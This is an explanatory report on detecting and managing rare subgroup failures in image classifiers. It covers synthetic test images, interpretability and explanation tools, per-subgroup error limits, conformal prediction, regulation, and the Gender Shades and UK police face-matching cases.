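Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, tested whether generated images can replace a small real test set. Their classifiers look for COVID-19 in chest CT images. They fitted Stable Diffusion 2.1 to real scans labelled with sex, age and diagnosis, and generated 71,037 images. They then compared two estimates of accuracy per demographic group, one from the generated images and one from 16,761 real images, with results on a separate set of 71,037 real images. The measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for guessing:

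| | Generated images | Small real test set |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the estimate, groups with under 1,500 images in the small real set | 0.081 | 0.183 |
| Average error of the estimate, larger groups | 0.178 | 0.070 |
| Rank correlation with the large real set | 1.00 | 0.61 |

The generated images gave better estimates for small groups and worse ones for large groups. The estimates also ranked the groups correctly, though there were only seven.

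These results probably make the generated images look better than they are. At least 65% of the large real set was also used to train the generator, so the generated images may resemble it more than they would scans from new patients. The generated images also matched the requested age poorly. A separate network, choosing among five age groups, identified the requested one in only 33% to 37% of them, compared with 20% by chance. Good agreement on age groups is hard to explain if many images don't show the requested age.

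### Do the failures carry over to photographs?

Wiles and colleagues made the broadest direct comparison. They first took 30 real images per prompt from Google Image Search for flies and crayfish. For 36 further failures, they downloaded up to 100 images per prompt and tested five ResNet-50 networks. The table shows how often networks made the specific mistake:

| Subgroup and mistake | Generated images | Real images |
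|---|---|---|
| Flies on flowers, labelled "bee" | 0.72% | 2 of 30 |
| Crayfish in nets, labelled "chainlink fence" | 1.73% | 4 of 30 |
| Flying robins, labelled "hummingbird" | 7.35% | 10.3% |
| Lighthouses on a small island, labelled "submarine" | 12.5% | 2.7% |
| Lighters with a flame, labelled "candle" | 41.7% | 2.6% |
| White, fluffy feather boas, labelled "Maltese dog" | 41.7% | 0% |

Only 6 of the 36 further failures appeared on real images. For the other 30, the networks never made the specific mistake, with or without the added description. Wiles and colleagues suggest that there were too few images, which is plausible for rare mistakes, since a 1% failure rate produces no errors in 100 images about 37% of the time. But too few images can't be the reason for the feather boa failure, because even a 10% failure rate would almost always produce at least one error in 100 images. Either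 the search results didn't show the described scene, or the failure was specific to generated images.

The error rate on generated images can thus be far too high, as for lighters, or far too low, as for ConvNeXt-B on orange minivans. A high rate is a reason to look for or stage real photographs of the subgroup, while a low rate is weak evidence that the classifier is reliable on that subgroup.

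## Whether a model's internals reveal its rare failures

A developer who has a classifier's weights can also examine what parts of the network respond to. If some part responds to snow and raises the score for "snowplow", that is a reason to test vehicles in snow, even if the test set contains none. This method works only if people can correctly identify what each part responds to, and if knowing it leads them to failures they did not already suspect.

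### Larger models are not easier to interpret

Larger models might be easier to understand because they have enough units to represent each visual feature separately. A unit is one of a network's internal outputs, such as a channel that produces high values for striped textures. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this on 767 units from nine networks with 6.8 to 89 million parameters, trained on 1 million to 400 million images.

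Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Random guessing gives a score of 50%. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. When the examples were photographs, people scored about 80% for every network. Networks with more parameters or more training images were no easier to interpret, and neither were those with higher ImageNet accuracy, which ranged from about 60% to 85%. People scored slightly lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, the oldest.

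Even the 80% depended on an easy task, in which the two new images were the most and least activating in the whole dataset. Scores dropped sharply for both networks that the researchers retested with slightly less extreme images. People therefore learn little about a unit's behaviour on other images from the ones that activate it most strongly. This is a problem for finding rare failures because an orange minivan may activate a "snowplow" unit only moderately and still change the classifier's decision.

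Participants can also score above chance without understanding the unit. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task for two of the networks but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the activation range. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, probably by ruling out the image that resembled the weakly activating examples. The ResNet-50 led 83% to 80% on the original task, but after subtracting these baselines, it scores about four points lower than the vision transformer.

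None of these scores measures errors on subgroups. People could understand a snow unit perfectly while the classifier still mistook minivans in snow for snowplows, and a network whose units are hard to understand could classify every minivan correctly. Larger models have higher average accuracy but often no better worst-group accuracy, and this can't be inferred from how readable their units are.

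### Sparse autoencoders

Single units are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these. It is a small network that rewrites an embedding as a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero for any given image. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, give the basic version:

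$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $x$ is the embedding, $z$ the list of features and $\hat x$ the reconstruction. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimise

$$L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once, so a larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features. To name a feature, a person looks at the images that activate it most. In the version Colin and colleagues used, most models had 7,680 features, of which only 38 could be active for any one image patch.

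Some of the features match recognisable categories. In DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled images, Olson and colleagues found features for whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. Of 491,520 features across all layers, 479 matched a category almost perfectly, while none of the network's 61,440 original units did. Those 479 are only about one feature in a thousand. Categories like whales are also broader than an ImageNet class, whereas the subgroups where errors go unnoticed are usually narrower than one.

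The autoencoder's training objective is another reason to expect rare subgroups to lack their own features. Suppose one image in 10,000 needs a particular feature, and the reconstruction error on that image is ten times as high without it. The average error then rises by only 0.09%, so learning the feature would barely reduce it. Ordinary classifier training neglects rare subgroups for the same reason.

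Results on unusual images are mixed. Olson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the autoencoder features instead of the original embeddings. For DINOv2, accuracy rose from 58.2% to 61.8% on ImageNet-A but fell from 75.2% to 66.3% on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions. For a ResNet, accuracy fell on every test set. The autoencoders lost some information about other kinds of image, perhaps because they were trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

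#### Newer models and readable features

Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare six vision transformers, and 377 participants gave answers that passed the quality checks. In one task, people studied examples of a feature and clicked where they expected it to appear in a new image. In another, they described a feature in words, and the researchers measured how similar different people's descriptions were.

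| Model | Clicking score (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained on labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained on labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The last four models are general-purpose, and all scored below ViT-B, which is about the same size. Colin and colleagues found no correlation between these scores and accuracy on other tasks, but six models are too few to rule one out, because a rank correlation across six has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The only comparison of sizes, ViT-S with ViT-B, slightly favours the larger model.

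Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest clicking score and agreement. A tester's confidence that they understand a feature is therefore a poor guide to whether the description is right.

Automatic scores are not yet a good substitute for such studies. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had a language model read captions of image patches, guess what a feature represents and predict where it would be active in other images. A feature's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. Most standard measures of autoencoder quality correlated weakly with this score and with one another. In a survey of 16 people, the language model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.62, but the survey covered only two features and 14 usable images, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13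 to 0.87.

#### Does the classifier use the feature?

A feature inside a model can point to a possible failure. *BlueGlass* (2025), for example, trained a sparse autoencoder on an object detector and examined the 64 strongest examples of each feature. One feature was active on regions that contained hands, which suggests that the detector might use a hand as a clue to the object next to it. But many objects in photographs are in someone's hand, so the feature could exist without affecting any decision. Testing this requires changing the feature or the image and checking whether the detector's output changes.

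*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that blurring the image regions marked by selected features of an aircraft classifier reduced the evidence for the predicted class more than blurring random regions did. The features were only partly interpretable, and some responded to more than one thing.

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) map how features in one layer feed into features in later layers. They multiply the strength of each link by how often its two features are active together. For 50 ImageNet classes, they then replaced the ten most strongly linked features with their average values. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, while replacing ten random features did not reduce it. This is good evidence that the links affect classification. The method flags possible spurious attributes without human labels by comparing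 the strength of a link with how often its features occur together. A person still has to decide whether a flagged link is a mistake, since "wheels" should contribute to "school bus" but "snow" should not contribute to "snowplow".

### Explanations when nobody knows what to look for

Many tools explain individual predictions rather than the whole network. The most familiar is the heatmap, which marks the parts of an image that most affected the prediction. Heatmaps can expose a spurious attribute if the tester already knows where to look. *ViG-Bias* (2024) used the known groups in CelebA and found that heatmaps covered the face, rather than the hair, more often in images where the spurious attribute conflicted with the label.

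Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder case. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In the faulty networks' training data, one class carried an artificial mark: a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the mark, they calculated

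$$\mathrm{SC}_j=P\big(f(x^{+})=j \mid f(x)\neq j\big),$$

where $x^{+}$ is the image $x$ with the mark added and $j$ is the class that carried the mark in training. A network counted as faulty if adding the mark changed its answer to $j$ in more than 85% of cases, and as normal if it did so in fewer than 10%.

They tested three kinds of explanation:

- Heatmaps of the image.
- Concept activation, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies as a set of example images.
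- A ranking of the training images that influenced a prediction most.

When the researchers tested directly for the tag or the stripes, heatmaps and concept activation could detect them, but both methods had trouble with the blur. Heatmaps also gave false alarms. On dog pictures with a tag, the researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag. The simplest kind of heatmap had a similarity of 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for the normal one, so it marked the tag whether or not the network relied on it.

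#### The study with 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. Some knew about the possible marks and some did not. The table gives the median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

| Explanation shown | Normal network, uninformed | Faulty network, uninformed | Normal network, informed | Faulty network, informed |
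|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None, predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No group of uninformed participants clearly rejected the faulty network, and even among informed participants, only those with concept activation did. Uninformed people did rate the faulty network one point lower with a heatmap or concept activation than without any explanation. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, which might lead a team to look more closely but would not stop a release.

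The study tested older tools on artificial marks, so a newer tool might do better. Its task was in one respect easier than finding a rare subgroup, because each faulty network had a single fault that affected nearly every image with the mark.

### Comparing explanations across many networks

An explanation could contain signs of a fault that people fail to notice. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) tested for such signs by replacing the human user with a second classifier that sees only explanations. For each planted artefact, the researchers trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks. The second classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then classified the other 60 networks as faulty or normal. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

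The results below are for a set of simple drawn shapes. The columns headed "unaffected" cover only images that lack the artefact and belong to other classes, so these images contain no sign of the fault.

| Planted artefact | Heatmaps, all images | Heatmaps, unaffected | Influential images, all images | Influential images, unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
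| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Explanations therefore contain information about a fault, sometimes even on images unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues also criticise how the earlier study measured the difference between explanations. In a toy example, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on one of that study's similarity measures, close to the 1.000 for perfect heatmaps.

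That criticism doesn't affect the 200 participants' ratings, and Cardozo and colleagues agree that people often can't see the signs. A developer also couldn't use their method to find an unknown fault, because the second classifier needs 70 examples of networks with the fault, and someone has to know what the fault is to train those networks.

### CB-SLICE

Newer methods try to describe the failure, so that a tester doesn't have to infer it from a heatmap. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a concept bottleneck model. This model first estimates which concepts from a named list are present, such as "webbed feet" or "lake", and then predicts the class from those estimates alone. If the prediction is wrong, the concept estimates show where the mistake arose.

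The method has three steps:

1. For each class, find the concepts that most affect the predictions on misclassified images.
2. Group the misclassified images by their scores for these concepts.
3. Describe each group by the concepts that most determine which images belong to it.

In the first step, the score of concept $i$ on an image is

$$T_i=(1-\hat c_i)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat y_{c_i=0}\,\|\,\hat y\big)+\hat c_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat y_{c_i=1}\,\|\,\hat y\big),$$

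where $\hat c_i$ is the estimated probability that the concept is present, $\hat y$ the predicted class probabilities, and $\hat y_{c_i=1}$ those probabilities after setting the concept to "present". $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The formula has a weakness when the network is confidently wrong. If the network gives a visible lake a probability of 1%, the effect of correcting that mistake counts for only 1% in the score.

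Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with other search methods on four datasets with known weak groups. The table gives precision at 10 for one way of training the bottleneck model:

| Dataset | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| CelebA | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
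| MNIST-Sum (sums of two digits) | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The Waterbirds test is harder than usual because the researchers drew the validation images from the training set, where birds on the wrong background are rare. But the comparison still gives CB-SLICE an advantage, because in all four datasets the list of concepts included the attribute behind a known failure: the background for birds, hair colour and makeup for faces, indoors and outdoors for pets, and "red" for digits. Measuring precision on Waterbirds with "land" and "water" removed from the list would be more informative.

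CB-SLICE also found groups that matched none of the known ones. In one, the network mistook landbirds for waterbirds after wrongly predicting that they were medium-sized. About 94% of medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds. The network classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone can't explain the errors. In another group, the network read a "3" on the right as a "2". These failures are plausible, but the researchers judged them only by inspection.

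The method can also indicate the kind of remedy a developer needs. If the concept estimates are wrong, the network has trouble recognising a concept. If they are right but the predicted class is wrong, the combination of concepts is probably rare in the training data, as blond men are in CelebA.

CB-SLICE explains a concept bottleneck model, so a developer with an ordinary classifier has to train or build one first, and that model may not make the same mistakes as the original. CB-SLICE also groups only misclassified images, so every group has an error rate of 100% by construction. Before deployment, the developer still has to measure the error rate on fresh images that fit the group's description.

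### DEXTER and UNBOX

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) needs no list of concepts or test images to describe what a classifier associates with a class. A language model fills in the blanks of a prompt, Stable Diffusion generates an image from it, and the classifier scores the image for the chosen class. DEXTER then uses the classifier's weights to calculate which word changes would raise the score, and repeats the process. The final words describe the classifier's associations. This takes about ten minutes per class, or a week for ImageNet's 1,000 classes on one machine.

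*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) does the same with only the classifier's output probabilities. One language model receives whether the last change to the prompt raised or lowered the score and suggests an edit, and another applies it. The search takes up to 1,000 steps of about 15 seconds each, or roughly four hours per class. On Waterbirds, it started from "a picture of a bird" and arrived at "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds, which matches the known spurious attribute.

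To test the words, both methods use CLIP to divide the training images into groups and then retrain the classifier with group DRO. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group afterwards:

| Source of the groups | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 47.7% | 62.6% |
| True group labels | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| Captions of misclassified images | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| DEXTER | 91.3% | 90.5% |
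| UNBOX | 90.0% | 88.6% |

These figures measure accuracy after retraining, not detection rates. Retraining with DEXTER's groups led to slightly higher accuracy than retraining with the true labels, even though the groups can't be more accurate than those labels, so differences of a point or two probably reflect the retraining and chance. The test shows that the words were good enough to separate the main groups in two datasets where each class has one dominant spurious attribute.

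The table also gives little evidence that access to the internals helped. Captions of misclassified images did as well as DEXTER without using the network's weights. UNBOX did slightly worse than DEXTER in the table but better in a test on ImageNet, where its words were closer to the true class names (0.64 compared with 0.47 for a ResNet-50). UNBOX's newer image generator and much larger language model may explain some of that difference.

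Searching for the words that raise a class's score is also poorly suited to finding rare combinations, because it shows what a classifier associates with a class but not which subgroups it misclassifies as a result. For "snowplow", the search might return "snow" and "orange", but a tester would still have to think to combine these with minivans.

### Do these methods answer the objection?

Adebayo and colleagues objected that explanation tools fail when the user doesn't know what to look for. DEXTER and UNBOX partly address this objection by suggesting attributes that nobody has named. CB-SLICE can suggest only attributes from its list of concepts, although it can reveal unexpected combinations of them.

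But the main tests use biases that the researchers knew in advance. In DEXTER's user study, for example, participants rated written reports on two classifiers that distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties. One classifier was trained on data with too many men in one age group and too many women in the other. The reports averaged 4.0 out of 5, but the researchers had told the participants about the biases. The ratings therefore show that the reports were clear and matched the known biases, not that the reports would have led anyone to discover those biases.

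Testing an attribute is comparatively easy once a tool has suggested it. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) tested a concept suspected of misleading a classifier by generating pictures of peafowl with and without it. The classifier recognised every peafowl in the pictures without the concept. When it misclassified a picture with the concept, it always answered "fire truck", although the picture clearly showed a peafowl and no truck. Results on generated pictures still need to be confirmed on photographs.

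To answer the objection convincingly, researchers could repeat the 200-person study with the newer tools. They would plant a failure on a rare subgroup, leave the attribute that defines the subgroup out of any list of concepts, and not tell the testers about the failure. A control group would search the same classifier's errors with Domino. If the testers who used the internals found the failure no more often than the control group, a developer would have little reason to spend time on the internals before release.

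## From subgroup results to a decision to deploy

Whichever method flags a weak subgroup, the developer then counts the classifier's errors on fresh images, and someone has to decide whether the error rate is low enough to deploy. The team should set the highest acceptable error rate before the test, because afterwards it is easy to choose a limit that the classifier already meets.

### Setting a limit for each subgroup

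The limit depends on the harm an error causes. Suppose an error leads to harm with probability $c$, and people accept a risk $r$ of harm each time the classifier handles an image of this kind. The highest acceptable error rate is then

$$e_{\max}=\frac{r}{c}.$$

Suppose a camera in front of a low bridge classifies each vehicle as a car or a truck and turns on a warning sign for trucks. If truck drivers who get no warning hit the bridge once in 200 passages, and the operator accepts one collision in 10,000 truck passages, the classifier may miss at most 2% of trucks. Mistaking a car for a truck only turns on the sign unnecessarily, so the operator accepts that error for 5% of cars.

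The risk $r$ applies to each passage. If the operator limited the number of collisions per year instead, the classifier could miss a large share of trucks in snow and still meet the limit, because few of them pass. Each of those drivers would face a much higher risk than the others.

A subgroup passes if the upper confidence bound on its error rate is below the limit. It fails if the lower bound is above the limit. If the limit lies between the bounds, the result is inconclusive, and the team needs more images to tell whether the classifier needs work.

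### One release, worked through

The table shows test results for the bridge camera. The team uses a one-sided 99% bound for each of the five subgroups, which keeps the chance of wrongly passing any of them below 5%.

| Subgroup | Images | Errors | Measured error rate | Upper bound | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 2,000 | 40 | 2.0% | 2.9% | 5% | Pass |
| Trucks, clear daylight | 600 | 4 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 2% | Pass |
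| Trucks, daylight rain | 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 3.3% | 2% | Unsettled |
| Trucks at night | 600 | 30 | 5.0% | 7.5% | 2% | Fail |
| Trucks in snow | 12 | 0 | 0% | 32% | 2% | Too few images |

A team that looked only at measured error rates would pass every subgroup except trucks at night and would rank trucks in snow as the safest.

For rain, the team collects 1,100 new images. It fixes that number in advance so that it can't stop at a lucky moment. The classifier makes 9 errors, the upper bound falls to 1.7% and the subgroup passes. (This extra test adds up to one percentage point to the chance of a wrong pass.)

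Testing on more night images would not help, because even the lower bound is above 3%. The team could retrain the classifier with more night images. It could also lower the probability threshold for answering "truck" after dark. That would cause more false warnings, but the result for cars leaves room for some. Either change produces a new system, and retraining that suppresses one shortcut can strengthen another, so the team has to test all five subgroups again on fresh images.

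To approve the classifier for use in snow, the team would need 228 snow images, all classified correctly, and it has 12. It therefore leaves snow out of the operational design domain, the conditions the system is meant for. This is only practical because a weather station can report snow independently of the classifier. Excluding trucks with an unusual trailer, for example, would be impractical because no such signal exists for them.

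The team releases the classifier for daylight without snow. At night a person watches the camera, and in snow the sign stays lit.

### Letting the classifier abstain

A system can also refer single images to a person. Conformal prediction is a way of deciding which ones. Instead of one answer, it gives a set of possible labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%:

1. Take labelled calibration images that the classifier did not train on, and give each a score $s(x,y)$ that is high when the classifier finds the true label $y$ unlikely. The simplest score is one minus the probability of that label.
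2. Find the threshold $\hat q$ that about 90% of these scores do not exceed.
3. For a new image, keep every label whose score is at or below the threshold:

$$C(x)=\{\,y : s(x,y)\le \hat q\,\}.$$

If $\hat q$ is 0.7, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 30%. If the model assigns a vehicle image a 95% probability of "car", the set is {car}, and the system can act on it. If it assigns 55% to "car" and 45% to "truck", the set contains both labels, and the system sends the image to a person.

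The guarantee holds on average for new images from the same source as the calibration images. That average includes the images the system refers, so the error rate among those it decides alone can be higher. Suppose the system refers 40% of images, and the sets for 10% of all images miss the true label. If each of those sets contains a single wrong label, the system is wrong on a sixth of the images it decides alone.

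#### Why one threshold can fail a subgroup

The 90% is an average too, so it can hide a rare subgroup just as average accuracy does. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, give the relation exactly. Let $\pi$ be the worst group's share of the calibration images, $F_{\text{wg}}$ the share of that group whose sets contain the true label (its coverage) and $F_{\neg\text{wg}}$ the coverage of all other images. For a target of 90%,

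$$0.90-F_{\text{wg}}=(1-\pi)\,\big(F_{\neg\text{wg}}-F_{\text{wg}}\big).$$

Average coverage can be 90% while the worst group's coverage is as low as 51%, if that group makes up 2.5% of the images and the other groups have 91% coverage. Measurements for waterbirds on land were close to this with an ordinarily trained classifier on top of CLIP.

The remedy is a separate threshold for each group. The system knows the background but not the type of bird, so it checks the label "waterbird" against the threshold for waterbirds on that background and "landbird" against the threshold for landbirds on it. The table shows worst-group coverage for the same ordinarily trained classifiers under both rules, with a target of 90%:

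| Image model | Waterbirds, shared threshold | Waterbirds, per group | CelebA, shared threshold | CelebA, per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.4% | 87.0% | 82.1% | 88.0% |
| CLIP | 50.9% | 85.4% | 82.2% | 88.6% |
| DINOv2 | 81.8% | 88.1% | 81.3% | 88.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 64.7% | 86.5% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

The worst-group results stay slightly below 90%, mainly because the lowest of four noisy measurements tends to be too low. The average over the groups was 90.2%.

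Octadion and colleagues also compared five training methods, four of them designed to help the worst group. Worst-group coverage differed between methods by up to 35.8 points with a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with per-group thresholds.

The paper's title slightly overstates these results. With CLIP on Waterbirds, retraining the last layer on balanced groups gave a worst-group coverage of 85.0% even with a shared threshold, about the same as the ordinary classifier reached with per-group thresholds. The retrained classifier also got 83.8% of its worst group right, and changing thresholds cannot improve the underlying predictions. But changing thresholds takes far fewer resources than retraining, and it came close to the target in every setting.

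#### What per-group thresholds cost

Per-group thresholds can make the sets larger. The average size grew for all four image models on Waterbirds, though it shrank for all four on CelebA. For the ordinary classifier with CLIP on Waterbirds, it rose from 0.98 to 1.21 labels. Since there are only two classes, at least 21% of images, and at least 28% in the worst group, must have received both labels, which gives the user no information about the class. In earlier work that Octadion and colleagues cite, people made decisions using such sets. Of the rules tested, equal coverage led to the largest differences in outcomes between groups, because it widened the gap in set size.

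In *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about clinical use, where protecting the hardest subgroup can enlarge the prediction sets for everyone. Their method reduced the gaps in coverage with sets of similar or smaller size, while keeping the overall guarantee.

For 90% coverage, a group also needs at least nine calibration images, or its prediction sets have to include every label. Even with 50 images, actual coverage varies by about four percentage points (one standard deviation) between calibration samples. The 12 snow pictures would be enough to calculate a threshold, but too few to make it reliable.

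Using these thresholds also requires knowing each image's group. At the bridge, a clock and a weather station are enough to determine it, but grouping people may require sensitive data. Octadion and colleagues used a second model to predict the group from the image, and worst-group coverage stayed within two points in 30 of 34 cases. They advise against this where the prediction would affect decisions about individuals. None of these thresholds protect subgroups that nobody has labelled.

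### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the safety and effectiveness of medical devices, including software, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. This regulation is binding, but the more specific recommendations for AI are in a January 2025 draft, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which is marked "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations" and "Not for Implementation". *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, by the law firm Fenwick, lists the kinds of evidence the draft refers to: sensitivity, specificity, AUC, counts of each kind of error, repeatability studies, and subgroup analysis to check for bias. An FDA agenda places the final version on its B-list, among the agency's lower-priority plans.

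The European Union's AI Act is law, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people or groups on whom the system will be used, and requires developers to check the data for biases and gaps. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the developer must declare in the instructions for use. Neither article sets a maximum error rate for a subgroup, so the developer has to choose and defend one.

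Both articles were due to apply to many systems from August 2026. On 16 June 2026 the European Parliament (2026) voted to postpone them, and by late July the change was in force, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amended law also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This matters for subgroup tests because measuring error rates by ethnicity requires knowing people's ethnicity.

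| Requirement | Status | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| US: medical devices must be safe and effective | Binding | Already applies |
| US: subgroup analysis in the FDA's draft guidance | Advice | Draft only |
| EU: data and accuracy duties, stand-alone systems such as those for law enforcement | Binding | 2 December 2027 |
| EU: the same duties, AI built into products such as medical devices | Binding | 2 August 2028 |

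Pinsent Masons, another law firm, gives the same two EU dates. The examples of systems come from Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, documents the best-known case of a subgroup failure in released classifiers. They tested three commercial services that classify faces as male or female. In two face datasets commonly used at the time, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people were lighter-skinned, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from 1,270 portraits of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They then split the results by each combination of gender and skin type.

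A year later Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini published a second audit on the same portraits, *Actionable Auditing*. The table gives error rates from both:

| Service | All faces, first audit | Lighter-skinned men, first audit | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, second audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
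| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Publishing the first audit's results evidently put pressure on the companies, since two services it had not covered did far worse in the second audit. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 31.4% and Kairos's was 22.5%. But the three companies in the first audit knew which test they had failed, so they may have improved more on these portraits than on other faces. The test set also includes only about 270 darker-skinned women, so Microsoft's 1.5% error rate is about four errors, and the 95% upper bound on that rate is still above 3%.

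In 2022 Microsoft went further and announced that it would withdraw gender classification from its face service altogether.

### Police face matching in the United Kingdom

Unlike a classifier, which picks a label from a fixed list, a face matching system compares one face, the probe, with a gallery of stored photographs and returns those that are similar enough. Its two main errors are missing the right person and returning a wrong one, and wrong matches become more likely as the gallery grows. If each comparison had a 1 in 1 billion chance of a false match, independently of the others, a search of 19 million photographs would return at least one wrong person 1.9% of the time. If the chance were 1 in 100 million, this would happen 17% of the time.

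British police search a gallery of about that size, the custody photographs in the Police National Database. They gained the search function in 2013 and upgraded it in 2021, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the function's accuracy by race, age and gender. The government commissioned that test in winter 2023 and published the results in December 2025. The *Summary* mentions no earlier test by demographic group, although police were running about 25,000 searches a month.

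The National Physical Laboratory, which carried out the test, found that the system returned the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the gallery. This figure does not measure wrong matches, since a system that returned all 19 million photographs would score 100%. The laboratory also found that "in a limited set of circumstances" the system was more likely to wrongly return people from some demographic groups, but the summary gives no rates for those groups.

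Two figures from facial recognition indicate how large such gaps can be. *AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), an article by the vendor CaraComp, cites a false positive rate of 9.9% for Black women, the highest of any group, in research behind a pilot of face matching on London officers' phones. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) repeats a finding about the system that was the most accurate as of March 2025. Its false positive rate for women from West Africa who were older than 65 was 358 times its rate for men from Eastern Europe between 35 and 50.

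The system's overseers learned of the problem late. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard about the bias only the week before publication, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The APCC (2025), the association of elected police commissioners, criticised the police for using the technology without adequate safeguards.

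The government's main safeguard was human review, in which a trained operator checks every possible match and an investigator has to find other evidence before acting. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026) quotes the police inspectorate's November 2026 report on how well this works, which found that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". RFR is retrospective facial recognition, the search of stored photographs. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Some users also searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several people, which makes the results less reliable.

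A developer who plans to refer uncertain images to a human reviewer has to test the reviewer and the classifier together, because the classifier's error rate alone doesn't measure how often reviewers accept its mistakes.

According to the summary, the Home Office has bought a new algorithm that can run without significant differences between groups, and planned to test it in operation in early 2026. The government also announced new laws and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (Home Office, 2026), published on 4 November.

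### Monitoring after release

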